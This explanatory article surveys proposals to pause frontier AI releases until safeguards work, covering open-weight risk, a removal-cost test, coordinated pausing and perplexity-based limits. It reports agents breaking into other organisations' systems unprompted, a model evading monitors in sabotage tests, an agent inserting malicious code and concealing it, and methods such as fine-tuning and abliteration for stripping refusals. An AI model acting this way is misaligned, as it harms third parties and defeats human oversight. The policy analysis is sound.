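# Pausing frontier AI releases until safeguards are in place

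## What is being paused, and what counts as a safeguard

A pause on frontier AI releases is a proposed rule under which developers would hold back their most capable AI models until they could show that the models' safeguards work and can't be easily removed. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A safeguard is any measure, built into the model or applied around it, that stops the model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. The AI policy scholar David Evan Harris has proposed one such rule. The wider question of whether to pause drew much more attention in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, each delayed work on new models for safety reasons.

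"Release" and "pause" can each mean several things. A developer can release a model by offering it through a paid service or by posting its weights for anyone to download. A "pause" can mean that a company stops selling models, stops training them, or merely stops using one for certain work.

### From training to release

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers first gather and clean text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on that data using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine its behaviour with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International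 AI Safety Report 2026*. During training, normally only the developer's staff can run or change the model, and they can stop or delete it at any time. Their control depends on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who stole a copy could also run and retrain the model. The evaluation group METR compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and found measures to secure the weights in eleven of them (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

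Developers often have their employees use a new model before customers can, a practice known as internal deployment. Employees use it to write software, help check other AI systems and research its successors. At this stage, employees and invited testers can use the model, but only the developer can retrain it or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internal deployment among the main gaps in what the public and policymakers know.

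In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other companies' software. Customers can use the model but cannot access its weights. The developer can retrain the model, tighten its filters, close an account or shut down the whole service. It can also release a model in stages. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in September 2026, it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme named Daybreak Blue (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Withdrawing a hosted model does not remove what other developers have already copied through distillation, a technique in which they train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one.

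An open-weight release puts a model's weights online, usually on a sharing site such as Hugging Face. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it for a new purpose and pass on the altered version. "Open-source" AI, in the strict sense, would also include the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. The developer can take down its own page but cannot delete the copies other people have made. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that licences do little to restore control. They cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its licence terms prohibited military use.

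### Safeguards, and what publication does to them

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard because none catches everything. Where a safeguard operates largely determines whether it still works after the model's weights are published.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | In a hosted release | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Before pre-training | The model never learned the removed material | Still in effect, unless someone trains the material back in |
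| Trained refusals | In the weights | The developer can strengthen them in each version | Present in the file, but holders can remove them |
| Input and output filters | In software around the model | The developer runs and updates them | Absent, unless the new operator adds its own |
| Monitoring | On the developer's systems | The developer can detect misuse and stop a task | The developer sees nothing |
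| Account bans and access limits | At the point of sale or login | The developer can shut a user out | No account exists to close |

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard in a model's development. Developers can remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge before the model trains on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists filtering among the priorities for open-weight models, along with pre-release tests in which evaluators deliberately retrain a model to be harmful.

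Refusals come from post-training, and they are imperfect even in a hosted model. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals without changing its weights. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other layers to catch. One such layer is classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

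Monitoring looks at longer stretches of behaviour. For Astra, OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and can halt a task midway, though they sometimes halt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to during certain sabotage tasks. If a developer detects misuse by a customer, it can close the account. Anthropic did so in 2026 after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

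Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer impose the filters, the monitoring or the bans. A joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on open-weight models describes safeguards run by the provider as "no longer universally enforceable" (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). A bank that runs an open-weight model can install its own filters, and the two companies advise businesses to add such controls, but someone who wants to use the model for an attack will leave them out.

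An open-weight model's refusals are built into the file people download, but they are easy to remove. Holders can retrain the model on new examples (fine-tuning) or alter its internals to suppress its tendency to refuse, which practitioners call abliteration. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for the word on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models, though it is unclear from that count how many could do serious harm. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task. Even *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to weights, accepts that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in guardrails with very little computing power. Both sides largely agree that refusals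 are currently fragile, and researchers are trying to develop training methods that would make them harder to remove.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, went further and told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". He is right about bans and filters run by the developer, but not about data filtering, because knowledge a model never learned can't simply be switched back on. The loss of safeguards can also be useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators found that the guardrails on leading hosted models blocked their analysis of the attack, so they used open-weight models to help finish it.

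### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

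- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold, as Axios reported the same day in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company's evidence included a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened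 operating system.

The designation affects when safeguards are required. Under the framework, a model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards against the severe harms themselves during development, regardless of OpenAI's release plans. OpenAI judged that Astra's protections met the standard and released the model on 3 September. It set the threshold and made the judgement itself, although in August it had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in the testing.

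Astra arrived during a run of accidents in testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them by date of disclosure: OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face (21 July), break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations (30 July), one by Meta's Muse (5 August) and three by Google's Gemini (18 September). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier, and The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. All these break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, so a rule that governed only release would not have covered them.

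### Three meanings of "pause"

A release pause is a temporary stop on making new models available outside the developer, lasting until the developer meets stated conditions. The developer can still train models and use them internally. A stop on training prevents more capable models from being created, and it is a development halt if it applies even to models that no one would release. A stop on some uses bars particular activities, such as having a model help build its successor, but lets the developer keep the model and perhaps sell it.

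Anthropic announced three kinds of pause on 30 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new frontier models, moved the start of pre-training for its next one from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. It also restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring.

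Amodei wrote on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Press accounts confused this delay with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the model's public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to release in the headline but training in the text. The release pause had no set end date and would last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models.

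OpenAI's pauses that year can be sorted the same way. In August it stopped some uses of Astra by suspending internal work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. After the Hugging Face intrusion it paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. In late September it stopped a release by halting the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks over the summer. The best-known earlier demand was a 2023 open letter, signed by Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which asked for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

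Company policies treat halting deployment and halting development separately. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development.

### Four positions

People who disagree about what to do next disagree mostly about which of these activities should stop, and on what evidence it may resume.

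- **Pause releases.** Developers should release no further powerful models until they can show that the safeguards work and that removing them would not be cheap.
- **Approve each advance on evidence.** Development should continue at a slower pace, with each step depending on tests and outside checks, as Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes.
- **Halt development.** Governments should forbid the creation of AI too powerful for humans to control, which is the aim of a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders.
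- **Do not hold releases back.** Restrictions on open models would cost more in innovation and liberty than they would gain in security, the view taken in the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*.

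## The case for a pause until safeguards cannot be cheaply removed

In December 2023, David Evan Harris proposed that governments stop all new releases of "unsecured" AI models, his term for models whose developers choose not to secure the weights, until developers had met a list of requirements (Harris, 2023, *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*). Officials in Washington and Brussels were then drafting AI rules, and some companies were lobbying to exempt open-source models. Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and once worked at Meta, whose Llama 2 was the best-known open-weight model at the time. Under his proposal, developers would also have to build safety features that attackers could not easily remove for "significantly less effort or cost" than it would take to "train a similar new model". Hosted models would face nearly all the same requirements, but not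 the pause.

### Why publication is different

A developer can withdraw a harmful model that it hosts, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had already pointed out that a patch doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody has to install it and someone exploiting the flaw has a good reason not to.

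Hosted services can also cap how much each customer generates. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware can write as many personalised scam messages as that hardware can produce, or search stolen databases for likely victims. Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on hosted models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used open models, including Llama 2, to find strings of text that defeated refusals. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, none of which had public weights.

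A release puts a powerful model within reach of groups that couldn't train one themselves. Harris estimates that hundreds or even thousands of militaries, intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates and terrorist groups have the staff and hardware to misuse such a model. Only a handful could train one, because training costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Altering an existing model is much easier. Seger and colleagues thought one graduate-level course would teach someone enough to fine-tune it. Using a copy someone else has altered is easier still. One of Harris's undergraduates installed "Llama 2 Uncensored" on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers to questions about bombs and mass killing. Harris compares his aim to nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep weapons in as few hands as possible even though it can't eliminate them.

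Harris concludes that each release is an "irreversible imposition of risk upon society". The developer decides to release the model and collects the benefits, while people who had no say bear much of the risk.

This conclusion also requires that the model be dangerous enough to matter, since publishing a harmless model is just as irreversible. In 2023 Seger and colleagues said they were not claiming that existing models were too risky to publish, and Harris's examples of harm that had already happened were mostly hate speech, deepfakes and sexual imagery. More worrying examples have appeared since. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, although MacCarthy does not say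 whether the answer would have worked.

People can also accept that publication is irreversible and still reject a pause. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, nearly matched the performance of the leading American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei did not sign. In a statement published by Anthropic, he agreed that nobody can withdraw released weights and worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years. He still opposed a ban, and wanted mandatory tests of whether a given open model adds risk. Irreversibility is a strong reason to demand good evidence before publication, but it doesn't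 show that every model needs to wait.

### What Harris would require

Harris set out to write rules for unsecured models and found that almost all of them made sense for hosted models as well. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, later reached a similar view, arguing that being open-source does not in itself make a generative AI system ethical or legal. The main requirements, with their position by late 2026, are these:

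- **Registration and licensing.** Developers would register models above a threshold, including existing ones, and could lose their licences for repeated violations. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced federal reporting requirements, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.
- **Risk assessments and independent audits before release.** The United States had a voluntary review programme by August 2026, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently left out open-weight models.
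- **Liability for reasonably foreseeable misuse.** Sites that host the models would share some of it. Existing negligence and product-liability law already covered part of this ground, though Seger and colleagues thought that its application to open models needed clarifying.
- **Identity checks on customers who buy powerful chips or cloud computing.** American controls on chip sales to China were in force, but they restrict a country rather than check each buyer, and Amodei described smuggling as rampant.
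- **Mandatory incident reports.** The authority receiving them would warn other developers. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models.
- **A regulator able to block releases.** The US government improvised in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 through the first export control aimed at specific AI models, as The Next Web reported.
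- **Deadlines for platforms and suppliers.** Social networks would have to label content by its origin, and makers of custom DNA would adopt precautions against weapons development. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, were still calling for stricter screening of DNA orders after gpt-oss came out in 2025.

The European Union had gone furthest towards such a list, with binding law that covers both open and closed models, but its detailed code of practice is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues note that the code focuses on safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

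The deadlines for platforms and suppliers matter because Harris did not expect better models to solve the whole problem. Scammers need platforms to reach their victims, and anyone making a biological weapon needs materials from suppliers. The pause would give these companies time to strengthen their defences.

Harris's thresholds, however, extend far below the frontier. A model would count as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, such as costing more than $100,000 to train or having more than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Harris wanted a standards body to revise the criteria regularly. He also says elsewhere in the essay that not all unsecured models pose a threat, which is hard to reconcile with his call to pause "all new releases". A pause aimed only at frontier models would need a much higher threshold, preferably based on dangerous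 abilities rather than cost or size.

### The removal-cost test

Harris's condition on removing safeguards can be written as an inequality:

R ≥ k × T

R is the lowest cost at which an attacker could disable the model's safeguards while keeping its dangerous abilities, including the cost of computing, data, skilled labour and failed attempts. T is the cost of training a similar model. The model fails if R is less than k times T, where k is a fraction between 0 and 1.

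An attacker who wants a powerful model without safeguards can either strip the safeguards from a published model, at cost R, or train a new model, at cost T. Publication saves the attacker T − R if R is less than T, and nothing otherwise. A model passes the test only if R is at least k × T, so publishing it saves an attacker at most (1 − k) × T.

A test based on how hard safeguards are to remove is more realistic than one that requires them to be permanent. Casper and colleagues write that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them hard enough. Harris's wording still leaves four things undecided.

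He gives no value for k, so it is unclear what "significantly less" means. If k is close to 1, removing the safeguards must cost nearly as much as training the model, and very few models could pass. A k close to 0 would let a model pass even if attackers could remove its safeguards for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

He also doesn't specify the attacker, but R depends on who it is. A state laboratory could remove safeguards more cheaply than an amateur could. More importantly, only the first attacker has to pay R. Whoever removes a model's safeguards can post the result, and everyone else can download it for almost nothing. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. Evaluators should therefore measure R for the most capable person who might share the altered model. Averaging over likely attackers would make the safeguards look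 stronger than they are.

"Similar" is just as ambiguous. It might mean equal performance on general tests, or equal ability at one dangerous task, which a smaller specialised model might achieve for less. "Train" could also include distillation, which Amodei describes as much more efficient in computing power than training from scratch. If regulators count distillation, T falls and weaker safeguards can pass. This has some logic, since publishing a model adds less risk when attackers have a cheap alternative, but it would let a developer pass the test because the world had become more dangerous.

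The last difficulty is that both costs change over time. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. When T falls this quickly, a model that fails the test can pass two years later with the same safeguards. R can fall as well, because researchers may discover a cheaper way to remove safeguards after the weights are public. The model would then fail a test it had once passed, and the developer could do nothing about it. Harris doesn't say when regulators should compare the two costs. They would at least need to leave a margin for attacks not yet invented.

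### Releasing in stages

Seger and colleagues worried about the same irreversible step as Harris but did not call for a general pause. They accepted that open-sourcing had so far brought more benefit than harm in most AI development, but expected this to change for some highly capable models. They first recommended that developers and governments recognise that some models will be too risky to open-source, at least initially. Their other recommendations were rigorous risk assessments, less risky ways of sharing models, detailed standards for releasing each component, and government oversight where the stakes are high. The assessments would include fine-tuning a model before release to see how dangerous it could become. They discussed both licensing and liability, and noted that only regulation can enforce compliance before a model is public, while courts apply liability after the harm.

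Özcan and colleagues have since developed this approach into tiers, in a proposal dated July 2025 and circulated more widely in 2026. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, much as the UK Biobank limits access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." Withholding those models works like Harris's pause, but under the tiered proposal the burden of proof grows with the model's capability.

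Restricted downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. A verified-access programme for a dangerous model would need to be far more secure, since a single leak of the weights would amount to an open release.

Thinking Machines, an AI developer, has tried a version of staged release. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a possible progression from limited access through an API, to monitored public access, to publication of the weights. Customers could also fine-tune a model on the company's systems, where the company can still monitor them and revoke access. Before publishing its Inkling models in 2026, the company retrained versions of them to comply with harmful requests. It found no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight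 models offered.

That is useful evidence about what happens once the refusals are gone, and more relevant than a test of the intact model. But Thinking Machines set its own standard and ran the fine-tuning study itself, though four outside organisations tested the models in other ways. The company also acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Its comparison with existing models has another weakness, which Özcan and colleagues identified in OpenAI's similar reasoning for gpt-oss. Each release raises the baseline and makes the next one look less risky, so a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in danger that no single assessment would catch.

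### Hosted models can go wrong too

A rule aimed at models with published weights may look arbitrary when so many recent accidents involved hosted models. MacCarthy accepts that closed models have produced some of the most disturbing incidents. He cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software repository and then to hide what it had done. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but it did not enter anyone else's systems. Customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning, and other developers can distil its abilities into a model without those safeguards. Thieves could also steal the weights.

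These examples show that hosted models need testing and security. They are also a reason to doubt that a pause on open weights alone would deal with the most serious risks. But the two kinds of release still differ. Harris conceded in 2023 that users could jailbreak hosted models, but said developers can fix such weaknesses when they find them. Good security can also reduce the risk of theft, whereas publishing the weights gives them to everyone. MacCarthy wants the government to review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail, rather than leave developers free to publish.

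Harris did not intend the pause to be permanent either. He supports open-source software, and says developers should be able to release unsecured models once they can show that nobody can repurpose them for harm. This is stricter than his removal-cost test, which a model could pass even if a rich and determined attacker could still misuse it. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a highly capable model might never meet the stricter standard, and the pause would in practice become a ban. Developers might be able to meet the removal-cost test, provided regulators can agree on how to measure removal cost.

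## The case for approving each advance on evidence of safeguards

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI agree with Harris that developers should have to show their safeguards work, but they don't want a blanket pause in the meantime. They would let companies keep building models up to a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. To go past it, a company would have to show that its safeguards were strong enough for the more capable model. This would delay weaker models little or not at all, but it might delay a very capable one for a long time.

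### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, worked out an early version of this idea in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
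4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose one company found that its new model could design a dangerous virus. It would stop work on that model, and rivals training similar models would stop too, since theirs might soon be able to do the same. Rivals are included because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue, which gives it a reason not to look hard for danger.

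Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model failed the auditor's tests. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but warned about antitrust law, since competitors who jointly agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

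The proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published in November 2026 differ in the same way. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's leaders describe something closer to an agreement between developers. Under both proposals, a company that reaches a preset threshold must produce evidence before continuing, whereas the 2023 scheme lets work continue until a test uncovers a danger.

### From aviation rules to a speed limit

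Amodei now favours binding rules, but in 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody knew enough about how the risks would appear or how to test for them. Anthropic had seen the problem in its own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, the least important ones can end up taking 95% of the effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

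Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how dangerous AI could be in cybersecurity. In June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes before they can carry passengers. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

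Amodei wanted the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. Aviation regulators can ground a plane that is already in service, and a government could order a company to take a hosted model offline. It could not recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded the weights, so approval before release would be its only effective control.

In his July statement on open-weight models, published by Anthropic, Amodei said the same mandatory tests should apply to "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also thought banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would achieve little, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

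Critics accused Anthropic of talking down open models to protect itself from cheaper competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. A testing rule would protect Anthropic less than a ban would, since its own models would also have to pass. But the tests would still be harder for open models to pass, because evaluators would need to judge them with their refusals removed, while a hosted model could pass with the help of filters and account bans.

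By September Amodei was worried about the pace of development itself. His view changed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, because companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he feared a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

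His September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

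On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) describe them in similar terms:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
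- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, under a system similar to bank supervision.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
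- **Pacing.** Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold if its safety had not improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

In June he had asked for regulators to have power over deployment. By November he also wanted them to be able to intervene in training and internal use, so that the law would cover accidents like that summer's break-ins. He wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule.

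The speed limit is the newest part of the plan. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement and the successor then does the same. He does not object to AI helping human developers. He proposes that a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one, so that researchers have time to study the new model first. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. The company could use the model for safety work in the meantime. If a company finished a much more capable model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave each model only about a month to help build its successor, and older models would have to do the rest of the work.

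The wait would apply only to a model much more capable than earlier ones. A law would have to define "much more capable" carefully, or a company could advance in steps too small to trigger the wait. Amodei admits that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one he wants lawmakers to impose.

### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI in fields such as medicine are too large to give up, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

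In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds Amodei's argument incomplete. He says the worry about authoritarian states seems to assume that America would stop while China carried on. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and if not, to rest his case on the other two reasons. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

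The last point matters most for a system of approvals, which depends on developers eventually being able to produce good evidence that a very capable model is safe. If they can't, an honest regulator would keep refusing approval, and the system would become the halt that Amodei rejects. His June essay allows for tougher measures, since future systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he doesn't think governments should legislate for that yet.

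### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity score

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. They want to limit how far superintelligent AI may surpass human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' goals, might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would base the first test on how well people can follow what a model is doing (monitorability), because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

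A threshold of this kind needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Evaluators take text the model has not trained on and record how much probability it gave to each token that actually followed. Then:

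L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity = e^L

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on. L is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Lower is better. For example:

- A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has L ≈ 2.30 and a perplexity of 10.
- A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has L ≈ 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

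The first model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

Pachocki thinks this simple score captures most of what matters. He believes a model gets its intelligence from training to predict a huge body of text, and that later techniques mostly draw it out. OpenAI's log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps. Powerful cybersecurity and mathematical abilities appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 an upgraded model began answering long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell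 from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model.

Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is his best argument for a general measure, because nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. It is also a weakness, because a company might learn from a score of 0.70 that something new is coming without learning whether to prepare for better hacking or better biology, which call for different safeguards.

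OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone". One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He sees some urgency because AI-led research could bring rapid advances in pre-training as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, notes that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

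### Why the scores don't compare well

Perplexity is useful for following one company's models over time. Comparing different companies is much harder, as Pachocki himself acknowledges.

Each laboratory tests on its own text, and some text is easier to predict. OpenAI's published scores come from a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so outsiders can't readily check them. Sharing the test set would help. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft's AI chief said that laboratories' scores were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

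Laboratories also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800. The first model's loss per token is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00, although neither model is better. On OpenAI's scale, that is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and models with serious hacking skills. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this distortion, but not the differences in test text.

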